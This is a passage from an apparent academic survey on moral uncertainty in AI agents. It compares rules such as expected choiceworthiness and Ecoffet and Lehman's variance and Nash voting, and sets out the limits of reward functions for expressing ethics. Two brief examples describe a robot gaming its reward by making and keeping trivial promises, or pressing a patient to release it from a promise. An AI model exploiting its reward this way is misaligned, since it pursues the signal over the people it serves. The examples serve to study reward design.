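Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options an agent starts with, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the final ranking. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 0.5, however small. They call this "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

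They propose two alternatives from statistics. The trimmed mean ignores the lowest and highest scores for each option, up to a chosen share of the credence at each end, and averages the rest. It is immune to theories whose total credence is no more than that share. The weighted median uses the score in the middle of the credence distribution and is not fanatical at all. The table compares the rules on the robot's choice and on Susan's, assuming that her credence that only human welfare counts has risen from 0.50 to 0.51.

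| Rule | Robot with 0.01 credence in deontology | Susan with 0.51 credence that only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Right room | Split the vial |
| Mean with 10 per cent trimmed at each end | Left room | Split the vial |
| Weighted median | Left room | Give the whole vial to the human |

The median is a bad guide for Susan. It scores the whole vial for the human at 50 and the split at 49, and the 0.49 credence that the chimpanzee's welfare matters just as much has no effect. Szabo and colleagues accept that any theory with a credence above 0.5 determines the median whatever is at stake, and they favour moderate trimming.

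Under trimming, a small change in credence can also decide whether a theory counts at all. With 10 per cent trimmed, a theory on which an option is an atrocity can have no effect at a credence of 0.09 but counts in full at 0.11. Splitting a theory can also weaken it. If a theory with a credence of 0.12 gives an option its lowest score, the agent counts that score in full, but if the designers split the theory into two versions with credences of 0.06 each, the agent discards one of them.

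Whether the robot's original choice is a mistake depends on what its credences mean. If 0.01 is the share of people who accept the theory, it seems unfair for them to overrule everybody else. If it is the probability that the theory is true, a 1 per cent chance of a terrible wrong may deserve attention, just as a small chance of fire is a reason to buy insurance. But the robot goes right only because its designers wrote −10,000 when they could have written −10. With deontological scores of −10 and −1, it would go left. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories share a scale, so their result applies only after designers have chosen a unit and doesn't help them choose it.

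### Acting on the most credible theory

An agent could avoid comparing units by following whichever theory it finds most credible, but it would then ignore the others completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.49 that members of a certain species have moral standing. She is considering an action that would benefit a human very slightly and harm those animals enormously. The action seems reckless, even though the theory she finds most credible, on which the animals have no moral standing, recommends it.

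The result also depends on how the agent divides theories. If it has a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.6 in deontology, it follows deontology. If the designers then distinguish three versions of deontology, each with a credence of 0.2, the agent follows utilitarianism, even when all three versions agree about the choice. If the list is divided finely enough, the agent might follow a theory in which it has a credence below 1 per cent.

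An agent that follows this rule has little reason to learn about ethics. If it has a credence of 0.51 in baking, it evaluates every plan by the baking standard, under which baking at once is best. By that standard, even a perfect adviser could at best tell the agent to do what it already planned to do, so any fee would be wasted. The same fault makes buying the letter from her future self look like a mistake on both of Susan's theories.

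Lockhart's rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible takes every theory into account, but it can lead to cyclic preferences. Suppose the robot at the women's refuge has equal credence in three theories. The first ranks the options, from best to worst, as lying, refusing and telling the truth. The second ranks them as refusing, telling the truth and lying, and the third as telling the truth, lying and refusing. If the robot picks whichever of two options is probably better, it prefers lying to refusing, refusing to telling the truth, and telling the truth to lying, because each preferred option has a two-thirds probability of being better.

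### The claim that moral uncertainty is irrelevant

We would not need a common unit if moral uncertainty had no bearing on what anyone ought to do. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, defends this view with an argument about blame. If what people ought to do depends on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to follow it. People do not deserve blame for acting as they ought to, given everything they believe. But a Mafia member who kills innocent people out of a sincere sense of duty to his "family" clearly does deserve blame. Harman concludes that what people ought to do usually depends on the true moral principles and their beliefs about ordinary facts.

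Harman's main example is a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some conservative speeches, he has a credence of 0.1 that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, maximising expected choiceworthiness means breaking his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused. Harman also discusses a slaveholder who has a credence of 0.1 that it is deeply wrong to beat his slaves. Hedging correctly leads him to stop, but Harman thinks it does so for the wrong reason. She thinks he should stop because he knows that he is beating captive people, whatever he believes about its morality.

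Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, argues against treating moral risk like factual risk. Carla, who is baking a cake, must not use a bottle that she is fairly sure contains sweetener but that might contain arsenic. Martha is fairly sure that eating steak is permissible, and Weatherson thinks she may eat it if she is right. He compares her to Bruce, who enjoys playing video games with his friends more than visiting a gallery but wonders whether "higher" pleasures contribute more to a good life. If Bruce's usual view of welfare is correct, Weatherson thinks he can rationally stay with his friends. He argues that going to the gallery would require Bruce to have an odd desire for his own welfare, whatever it consists of, just as refusing the steak would require Martha to care about morality in the abstract.

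Weatherson admits that his view is not particularly intuitive. The comparison with Bruce is persuasive mainly because little depends on one evening. If Bruce thought there was a 10 per cent chance that his choice would ruin his life, ignoring that possibility would look much less reasonable, even if the doubt came from philosophy.

In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Sepielli (2017) answers that the relevant probabilities need not be the ones a person holds. The father's credence of 0.1 does not make the conservative view 10 per cent likely, and Sepielli puts its probability at about zero. A machine therefore has reason to assess moral evidence carefully instead of copying the opinions in whatever speeches it hears. But Sepielli's answer does not provide an independent way to find the right probabilities, and he acknowledges that his figure expresses his own credence.

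Sepielli also argues that people need a rule for making their best attempt to do what they have reason to do. Someone who does not know which principle is true cannot use "Follow the true principle" as that rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further argument by Podgorski that when people's moral and factual beliefs depend on each other, ignoring the moral ones can lead them to choose acts they are certain are worse. Suppose a patient asks for a drug, and his doctor thinks it 10 per cent likely that he is in pain. She divides her moral belief equally between the view that his request is enough to justify giving him the drug and the view that only pain could justify it. A perfectly reliable colleague then tells her that giving it is right, without saying why. Her probability that he is in pain rises to 0.1 / 0.55, or about 18 per cent. Suppose also that the drug does as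 much good if he is in pain as it does harm if he is not. If only pain can in fact justify the drug, a rule that applies that principle to her factual probabilities requires her to withhold it, even though she is certain that giving it is right. Harman accepts a similar result in a case where an oracle tells a man with bad moral views to press a button.

Harman's argument is hard to apply to a robot that cannot deserve blame, but it applies to its builders. On her view, their moral doubts would not excuse them if the robot did something wrong. They would still need to give it a rule it could follow without knowing the true moral principles.

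### Letting theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman brought these questions into reinforcement learning, in what they describe as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty in machine learning. They replace the single reward function of an MDP with a choiceworthiness function Wᵢ(s, a, s′) for each theory i. The agent also estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the total future choiceworthiness it can expect under theory i after taking action a in state s. These estimates assume that the agent will then follow its compromise policy, which may differ from the one theory i recommends.

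One approach is to look for a compromise that gives each theory a "proportional say", meaning influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its scale. Choosing a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, would do this in one sense. But if a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent recommended a catastrophic act, an agent that drew a theory at every step would almost certainly carry out that act eventually. The chance would be 63 per cent after 1,000 steps.

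In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes for the whole episode. At each step, it can spend votes for or against any action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to vote in the way that maximises its own theory's choiceworthiness, in competition with the others.

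Credence should scale the votes rather than the budgets, because scaling the budgets would reward theories for splitting. Suppose that utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4, and that casting v votes uses v² of a theory's budget. Budgets of 0.6 and 0.4 allow 0.77 and 0.63 votes, so utilitarianism wins. If deontology splits into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each, each version can cast 0.45 votes, and their combined total of 0.89 beats utilitarianism's 0.77.

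Variance voting does not let programs choose their votes. It calculates them from the Q-values, after putting every theory on a scale with the same average spread. With k actions, let μᵢ(s) be the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over the actions in state s. The spread of theory i is the square root of

σᵢ² = E[(1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²],

where the expectation covers the states the agent meets under its policy. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

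Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten also multiplies its spread by ten, so its vote stays the same.

If the agent calculated the spread separately for each choice, it would ignore the stakes. In the trolley problem with one switch, each theory's two options would always be equally far apart after rescaling, and the more credible theory would win whether the trolley threatened two people or ten. Averaging over states avoids this. In training, Ecoffet and Lehman drew X evenly between 1 and 10. Treating each episode as one decision, the spread is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, so the agent switches if

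C(X − 1) / 2.6 > (1 − C) / 0.5,

where C is its credence in utilitarianism. The threshold is about 0.84 with two people on the track, 0.57 with five and 0.37 with ten. The scale therefore depends on which situations the designers expect. If they had trained the agent only on small accidents, the same five deaths would have carried more weight.

### Four trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both systems on four small grids.

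| Problem | Change from the classic version | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | None | More credible theory wins whatever X is | Switches more readily as X rises |
| Double | The agent can also push a large man in front of the trolley, and the side track has two people | Pushes or does nothing, and almost never switches | Switches when credences are similar |
| Guard | The agent must lie to a guard before pushing | Seldom lies without then pushing | Seldom lies without then pushing |
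| Doomsday | The agent can also cause a huge disaster | Ignores the extra option | Does nothing more often, though it never chooses the disaster |

Nash voting is insensitive to the stakes in the classic trolley problem because both programs spend their whole budget, however little they stand to gain. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and did not know how many people the second would threaten, the programs saved votes if the first accident was small, so the outcome depended somewhat on the stakes.

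A different error appears in the guard problem, where agents trained with ordinary Q-learning often lied to the guard without then pushing the man. This is pointless under the utilitarian theory and wrong under the deontological one. Q-learning estimated each theory's values as if the agent would follow that theory at the next step. The utilitarian vote for lying was therefore based on a later push, which the deontological vote then blocked. The error largely disappeared when each theory's estimates used the action the agent would actually take next.

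These tests are simple, and Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once. Nash voting was often unstable, and when it was, they chose the plot they judged most representative. Variance voting can also fail to settle. In one problem they describe, each of two actions leads to states that change the spreads in favour of the other action, so the agent switches between them forever. A short calculation supports the main results for variance voting in the double and doomsday problems.

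In the double problem with five people on the main track, the scores are as follows.

| Theory | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If this is the agent's only decision, both theories have a spread of about 1.70, so the agent can compare the scores directly. With a credence C in utilitarianism, it prefers switching to doing nothing if 3C > 1 − C, or C > 0.25. It prefers pushing to switching if C > 3(1 − C), or C > 0.75. Between these values it chooses switching, although neither theory ranks switching first. Nash voting would go straight from doing nothing to pushing at C = 0.5.

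The doomsday problem shows the cost of this method. Disaster scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so both theories rank it last by a wide margin. Without it, a one-step version of variance voting with five people on the track has a threshold of 0.5 for switching. Adding the disaster raises the utilitarian spread from 2 to about 140 and the deontological spread from 0.5 to about 4.5. The agent now switches if

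4C / 140 > (1 − C) / 4.5,

so the threshold rises to about 0.89. An agent with a credence of 0.8 in utilitarianism would let five people die because it could also do something that nobody recommends. If the agent simply maximised expected choiceworthiness with these scores, its threshold would stay at 0.2.

Designers could delete any option that every theory ranks below the same alternative. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that adding a third theory that ranks disaster highly would bring the option back, even if that theory had only a tiny credence. They connect the problem to Arrow's theorem, which says that any deterministic voting system that always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must make one voter a dictator. Variance voting respects unanimity, and they suspect that Nash voting does not.

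Their agents also treat credences as fixed. The agents train with many different credences, so designers can change the numbers without retraining, but the agents never learn which theory is correct and so have no reason to ask. Adding a hidden moral state would give them a reason. In Cake or Death, rescaling both standards to the same spread makes baking and killing equally good at even odds, and makes asking a perfect companion worth twice as much as either. Rescaling also removes the difference between killing three people and killing thirty, unless the agent averages the spread over decisions with different numbers of people. Because the spreads depend on where the agent goes, its own behaviour could change how much a theory counts, even if its credences obeyed conservation of expected ethics.

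### Weights that depend on the situation

Szabo and Modgil keep expected choiceworthiness but adjust the credences for each action. For example, their firefighting robot gives utilitarianism less weight when evaluating the insulin room because its processor is slow. They multiply the robot's 0.6 credence in utilitarianism by 0.1, which gives 0.13 after rescaling. They also consider a more cautious method that uses the smaller of the two numbers, which gives 0.2 after rescaling. They do not claim that people adjust credences in either way, or that agents should.

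Either method can make the robot save the patient even when every theory favours the insulin. In the example where saving the patient scores 2.61 and the insulin scores 2.2, one theory is ordinary utilitarianism and the other is a two-level version that follows simple rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it does not. The two-level theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, so the slow processor does not affect that score, but its score for the insulin depends on the same weak forecast that ordinary utilitarianism uses.

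The adjusted numbers are no longer probabilities that the theories are true, and they also measure reliability poorly. Both theories' scores for the insulin have a reliability of 0.1. Multiplying both credences by 0.1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 restores the original 0.6 and 0.4, so the robot treats two very unreliable scores as if they were fully reliable.

The robot could keep its credences fixed and adjust the scores instead. Suppose a score with a reliability of 0.1 has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and if it is wrong, the robot knows only that such scores average 1. In the example, ordinary utilitarianism's scores for both rooms have a reliability of 0.1, while the two-level theory's score for the patient is fully reliable.

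| Theory | Credence | Insulin: original and adjusted score | Patient: original and adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 → 1.0 | 0 → 0.9 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 → 1.3 | 3 → 3.0 |
| Weighted average | | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The robot still saves the patient, but it no longer overrules a unanimous verdict, because the two-level theory also favours the patient once the poor forecast is taken into account. The average of 1 is an assumption. If unreliable scores averaged 3, the two-level theory would still favour the insulin, and so would the robot.

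Some of Szabo and Modgil's other reasons for adjusting credences are unrelated to forecasting. In one example, a rule against vehicles in a park gives a bad result when an ambulance needs to enter. This is evidence against the rule as written, so a Bayesian update could lower its probability in every situation, not only this one. They also describe a self-driving car in a tunnel that can save three pedestrians by killing its passenger. If the car could instead scrape along the wall and perhaps injure some of the pedestrians, they argue, sacrificing the passenger would go beyond what morality requires, so the credence in utilitarianism should fall. But the new option does not change the evidence for utilitarianism. If the sacrifice is now optional, a moral hypothesis needs some way to represent acts that are good but not required.

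## What a reward function can and cannot say about ethics

Acts that are good but not required are awkward for an agent that maximises reward, because such an agent always takes the best option it can find. Several other moral ideas may also not fit into a reward function. Researchers have mostly assumed that ethics does fit: Vishwanath and colleagues list 22 papers that changed the reward function to produce ethical behaviour, against 8 that changed the policy. The assumption resembles Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Applied to ethics, it needs an argument like this one:

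1. Moral preferences between uncertain prospects meet the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The moral value of a course of events is the sum of the values of its steps.
3. The state records everything that matters morally.
4. A single number can capture the moral value of each step.
5. Therefore, some reward function expresses the correct moral view.

Whether a reward function can express a moral view depends on what "express" means. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if a moral view holds that exactly one action is right in every state, a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other is enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require more, that the reward function rank all policies correctly. They argue that agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the order of the others matters too.

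### Preferences that break the axioms

Expected utility theory has four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

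Preferences that meet all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms rank prospects by the average of some number. Eckersley's conditions on populations together produce a cyclic ranking, which violates transitivity. Completeness is also doubtful. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must give up incomparable values. Sartre's student, torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French Forces, might not find the two options equally good. If he did, a free train ticket to the army camp should be enough to make him join, and it probably would not be.

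Independence conflicts with some ideas of fairness. If Ann and Bob need the same kidney equally badly, giving it to either is equally good, and independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than picking Ann. But many people think the toss is fairer. A designer can reply that "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" and "Ann gets it because the robot picked her" are different outcomes. Preferring the toss is then consistent with independence, but the state must record how Ann was chosen.

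### Absolute prohibitions under risk

If killing an innocent person is so bad that no benefit could make up for it, any prospect with a chance of killing is worse than every prospect without one. Then no gamble between a great benefit and a killing is exactly as good as a small benefit, which violates the continuity axiom. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove that such a view can satisfy the other three axioms, but that representing it takes a pair of numbers instead of one.

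The method resembles the two-score treatment of lying at the refuge, in which the second score only breaks ties. It makes an agent just as cautious. Shakerinava and colleagues say their method suits only goals that cannot be traded off.

In a known environment, a large enough penalty for killing can ensure that the safer policy always scores higher. If policies with different chances of killing differ by at least 0.001 in that chance, and by at most 50 in their other benefits, any penalty above 50 / 0.001 = 50,000 is enough. The same penalty might be too small in a new environment with smaller differences in risk or larger differences in benefits. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) therefore advises against penalties when rewards have no upper limit. It also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a violation, because that would raise a reward of −5 to 0 and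 make two violations no worse than one.

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues for prohibitions because an AI that concludes it should kill millions of people is more likely to have faulty goals than to be right. To allow for everyday risks, Barrington's agent calculates how badly each act can be expected to violate its duties, rounds the result, and compares benefits only between acts that tie. Suppose that each killing scores −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. If driving to a supermarket has a one in ten million chance of killing someone, its score rounds to 0. An act with the same chance of killing a billion people scores −100, so the risk still counts against it.

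Rounding violates independence, however. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, pulling the trigger kills Amber but saves many other people. Otherwise, it only frightens her. If Ronnie knows the loaded chamber is in position, he should not pull the trigger, because of his duty not to kill. If he knows it is not, he still should not, because he would frighten Amber for nothing. But if he doesn't know, the expected violation of −0.01 rounds to 0, and he should pull the trigger because a 1 per cent chance of saving many lives outweighs a likely fright.

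An agent could also divide one certain killing into 1,000 acts, each with a 0.1 per cent risk of killing that rounds to 0. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has taken some risks, which requires it to remember those risks. Designers who want an absolute prohibition must therefore accept either extreme caution or a violation of the independence axiom. No single reward function expresses either version of the prohibition in every environment.

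### Value that does not add up

Even if moral preferences meet all four axioms, the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify a fifth axiom that removes this dependence. It says that putting the same step t before two courses of events multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, γ(t), between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences meet all five axioms exactly when the value u of a course of events satisfies

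u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where h is whatever follows t, and r(t) is a reward that depends only on t. This is a Markov reward, the kind that an MDP uses.

Some moral views don't meet the fifth axiom. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more if the person who receives it is worse off. Suppose the moral value of a life is the square root of its total well-being. The same treatment would then need two different rewards, because ten units of pain relief add √10 (about 3.2) for someone with a total of 0, but only √100 − √90 (about 0.5) for someone with a total of 90.

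Skalse and Abate prove that choosing different rewards would not help. If γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank every possible course of events the same way, their totals can differ only in their unit and zero point, so one total can't be the square root of the other. The same result rules out ordinary risk aversion, such as preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Designers could find rewards that work in some simple environments, but they would have to know the environment in detail, and the rewards might fail elsewhere.

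A designer could also combine rewards without adding them, for example by judging a hospital stay by its worst moment. This rule can be applied step by step, because the worst moment of a stay is the worse of its first moment and the worst of the later ones. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) extends standard planning methods to a broad class of rules with this structure.

### The same protocol for both patients

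A hospital robot treats two patients, one after the other, and can give each protocol A or protocol B. The protocols work equally well, but fairness requires that both patients get the same one. The model's states record only which patient is next.

Let r₁ be the reward for treating the first patient and r₂ the reward for treating the second. Ignoring discounting, the values V of the four policies are related as follows:

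V(AA) + V(BB) = r₁(A) + r₂(A) + r₁(B) + r₂(B) = V(AB) + V(BA).

AA and BB have the same total value as AB and BA. If AA and BB both have the highest possible value, V\*, then AB and BA add up to 2V\*. Neither can be worth more than V\*, so both are worth exactly V\*. The robot therefore has no reason to avoid mixing the protocols. Discounting multiplies r₂ by γ in all four policies and does not change the argument. Requiring only that each fair policy beat each unfair one would not help, because the fair pair would then need a higher total than the unfair pair.

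A designer could reward protocol A alone, but the robot would then rather have one patient on each protocol than both on B. If the first patient were allergic to A, the robot would still give A to the second.

The rule also breaks the fifth axiom. If the first patient gets A, giving the second patient A is better than giving them B, so γ × [u(A) − u(B)] must be positive for the step "give A". If the first patient gets B, giving the second patient B is better, so the same expression must be negative for the step "give B". Since γ is never negative, u(A) would have to be both larger and smaller than u(B).

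Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, used an almost identical example, in which an agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. They studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of courses of events. For each kind, they proved that some environments have tasks for which no Markov reward works. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, state the result for every finite environment, which is too strong, because designers can reward the acceptable actions if there is only one state.

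The 2021 paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. In tests on small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, nearly every setting included some randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies that had no suitable reward function. Such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

A reward function also cannot express preferences about what an agent would do in states it never reaches. Suppose two robots behave identically because nobody ever asks them a dangerous question, but only one would have answered it. Both have the same expected total reward under any reward function, so none can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences because the two policies produce the same events. That is reasonable for judging conduct, but anyone judging character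 would want to distinguish the robots.

### Adding memory

The two-patient rule needs only one extra bit of memory, to record which protocol the first patient got. This splits the second patient's state into two, one for each protocol. Suppose each treatment earns a reward of 5 and a mismatch subtracts 3.

| Treatments | Total without memory | Total with memory |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | 10 |
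| B, then B | 10 | 10 |
| A, then B | 10 | 7 |
| B, then A | 10 | 7 |

The reward is now Markov, because the enlarged state contains the relevant part of the past. A reward machine similarly adds a small set of states that track what has happened and determine the reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes the use of these machines as a recent trend. Prioritarian designers could likewise add each person's total well-being to the state.

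The same fix works for promises. Suppose a robot promises to bring a patient her glasses before the end of its shift. A bit records that the promise is outstanding, and the robot loses 10 if the shift ends before it keeps the promise. If the promise reassures her, and that reassurance is worth 2, the robot should promise only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to succeed. At exactly 80 per cent, the expected value of promising is 2 − 10 × 0.2 = 0.

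If the designers instead gave the robot 3 for each promise it kept, it could earn an unlimited reward by making and keeping trivial promises. They can prevent this by subtracting 3 when the robot makes a promise and returning the 3 when it keeps the promise. Abel and Ho give a similar example of a runner who is rewarded for beating yesterday's time. Unless she is also penalized for slowing down, her best strategy is to alternate between slowing down and improving. A promise can also end because the patient releases the robot from it. The state should record this, but the robot then has a reason to press her for a release.

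Memory makes planning harder because it increases the number of states. Ten independent promises multiply that number by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and twenty by about a million. Someone also has to decide in advance which parts of the past matter.

### One number for several values

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that a single reward often compresses several values into one objective and hides the trade-offs between them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several reward functions if and only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of those functions. Their result resembles a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining individuals' preferences into a group's.

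Suppose one plan gives two patients benefits of 10 and 0, a second gives them 0 and 10, and a third gives each 4. Someone who judges a plan by its worst-off patient will choose the third. A weighted sum of the benefits, with weight w on the first patient and 1 − w on the second, gives the plans scores of 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weights rank the third plan first.

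The robot could remember what each patient received and earn a final reward equal to the smaller benefit. The third plan would then score 4 and the other two 0. But designers also have to decide whether fairness concerns people's prospects or what they actually get, and this reward assumes the latter. If the robot tosses a coin between the first two plans, each patient can expect a benefit of 5, which is better than 4. Yet the final reward is always 0, because one of them is certain to end up with nothing.

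Expected choiceworthiness with fixed credences is a weighted sum of the moral theories' scores, so a single reward can express the goal of maximising it. Many other compromises between theories, such as ranking policies by the weighted median of the theories' scores, do not reduce to a single reward.

Skalse and Abate also discuss modal tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as what does. One example is that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. Ethics has similar requirements. A patient who is happy to stay in hospital may never try the door, but it still matters whether a robot has locked it. In any one building, designers could list the states in which the patient cannot leave and penalise them. But no ordinary reward function expresses this requirement in every environment, so they would have to repeat the work for each new building.

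### Permissions and acts beyond duty

The two-patient model also shows why permissions are difficult to express with a reward function. Suppose the robot may use either protocol on each patient, provided it uses protocol A at least once. If AA, AB and BA are all optimal, then BB is optimal too, by the equation above. A reward of 1 for each use of A separates the acceptable policies from BB, since AA earns 2, AB and BA earn 1, and BB earns 0. But a robot that maximises this reward will always choose AA, even though AB and BA are also permitted.

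Acts beyond duty are hard to represent with a reward function. Suppose that entering a burning house to save someone scores 10, calling the fire brigade scores 6 and walking away scores −20. Most people would say that calling is enough and that entering the house is heroic. These scores rank the acts correctly, but an agent that maximises reward must enter the house. Giving the first two acts equal scores would make calling acceptable, but the scores would no longer rank entering the house as better.

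Designers could keep the scores and require the agent to reach only a threshold, such as 6. Calling would then be enough, and entering would be more than required. The threshold has to apply to each emergency separately, because a threshold on the total would let good deeds offset bad ones. For example, seven heroic rescues followed by walking away would total 50, more than the 48 required for eight emergencies.

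Abel and Ho list this approach, known as satisficing, among the goal languages that can express more than a Markov reward can, and mark its computational advantages as unknown. The moral difference between duty and heroism comes from the threshold, which is not part of the reward function.

### Rewriting a theory as a ranking of outcomes

Defenders of reward functions can answer many of these cases by including more in the outcome, such as whether a promise was kept, two patients were treated alike, or a kidney was allotted by a fair draw. Philosophers call this consequentialising. They start with the acts that a moral theory permits, then construct a ranking of outcomes under which those acts have the best results. Adding memory to an MDP does much the same thing. If consequentialising always worked, designers could use one kind of planner for every moral theory.

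One objection to encoding ethics as a reward function is that the same method can encode arbitrary rules. A reward of +1 for each prescribed action and −1 for any other can represent a rule against lying, but also a rule to turn left on Tuesdays. The designer must already know the right act in every state, so the reward offers no guidance in new cases. Bowling and colleagues raise a related objection to defining goals as behaviour, which leaves the agent little to work out.

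Critics also object that the new ranking can reverse the explanation of why an act is wrong. A deontologist may think that a broken promise makes an outcome worse because breaking promises is wrong, not the other way round. An agent that stores only scores cannot represent this disagreement, just as it cannot distinguish the two versions of utilitarianism that always lead to the same choices.

Some duties also depend on who acts and when. A reward function can easily penalise killings by the robot without penalising killings by others, so it can forbid the robot to kill one person to stop someone else killing two. But suppose a software fault will make the robot kill two people tomorrow unless it kills a technician today. If each killing by the robot scores −1, killing the technician scores −1 in total and sparing the technician scores −2, so the reward function ranks killing the technician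 higher. A strict duty not to kill would forbid it. To match that duty, the robot's ranking of outcomes has to change from day to day, so that it always treats a killing now as worse than two later.

Some theories allow for tragic dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. With finitely many options, a ranking always puts at least one at the top, so a rule that permits the best option always permits something. Consequentialising can reproduce much moral behaviour, but only if someone has already worked out what the theory requires, and it may not preserve the theory's reasons.

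### Four kinds of moral judgement

Knoks and Slavkovik ask which moral judgements the parts of a reinforcement learning system can represent. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies the basic concepts behind judgements about what to do, and distinguish four main families of concepts:

- Deontic concepts include right, wrong, required and permitted. They do not come in degrees.
- Evaluative concepts include good, bad, better and neutral. They do come in degrees.
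- Fittingness concepts include justified and appropriate, and apply to a person's response. Donating to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is fitting, but donating because most doctors have brown eyes is not.
- Reason-related concepts concern what counts for or against an act, and how strongly.

They also distinguish overall judgements from the considerations that contribute to them. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner but sees a child drowning. Overall, she should save the child, but her promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it explains why she should apologise afterwards.

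If a reward function represents morality, a policy that maximises it can be the best, right and justified one. An individual reward comes in degrees, so it cannot stand for rightness or fittingness. It could represent a reason, or how good an act is in some respect. But an ordinary reward function gives each action in a state a single number, which leaves room for only one kind of reason. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is pleasant but unhealthy, and a score of −3 does not show that there were considerations on both sides. Knoks and Slavkovik add that reasons of different kinds should be more than numbers that can always be added together.

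They apply this analysis to three systems. The first is Cake or Death, as Abel, MacGlashan and Littman modelled it in 2016. In the second, by Noothigattu and colleagues, a program plays Pac-Man and has to avoid eating ghosts. It learns one policy from the game's points and another from demonstrations, then switches between them. The third, by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values in a fixed order.

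| System | What Knoks and Slavkovik approve of | Their main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Cake or Death | It has a true ethical utility function, so moral terms apply | The agent learns only one of the morally optimal policies, is moral only incidentally, and has no goal except acting morally |
| Pac-Man | The agent has a goal besides acting morally | The rewards learned from demonstrations mix success in the game with avoiding ghosts, so there is no separate moral standard |
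| Ranked values | Several reward functions leave room for different kinds of reason | The order never changes, and the agent's own success counts as a moral value that can outrank others |

The objection to ranking moral considerations in a fixed order is convincing, because a child's life outweighs a dinner promise, but a serious promise can outweigh a small benefit to a child.

The case against Cake or Death is weaker. The agent learns only one morally optimal policy, which is to ask first. Baking at once is also optimal if baking is right, and so is killing at once if killing is right, but without discounting, only asking first is optimal in both cases. The agent doesn't know which case it is in and can follow only one policy, so it loses nothing by not learning the others.

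Knoks and Slavkovik call the agent's morality incidental because its policy is "sensible" only in the sense that it maximises expected reward. They think this has little to do with whether the policy is morally good, right or fitting. In this model, however, the reward for each act is its score under the true moral standard, so maximising expected reward means maximising expected moral value. Expected value can also matter to what is right, as in Jackson's case of the physician who ought to prescribe the drug that she knows is not the best.

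The objection is still partly right, because the planner would optimize any other reward just as effectively. The agent therefore acts morally only if its designers chose suitable moral hypotheses and described the companion correctly.

The moral theory in the example is odd. Knoks and Slavkovik compare it to an agent that wonders whether self-interest requires it to eat nutritious food or commit suicide. The fault is in the example, not the model, because the two standards could instead be the doctor's two views about whether a patient's refusal always binds her, and the calculation would have the same form. Another complaint, that the agent has no goal except acting morally, also concerns a simplification. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives an agent one reward for delivering packages and a separate one for its moral conduct.

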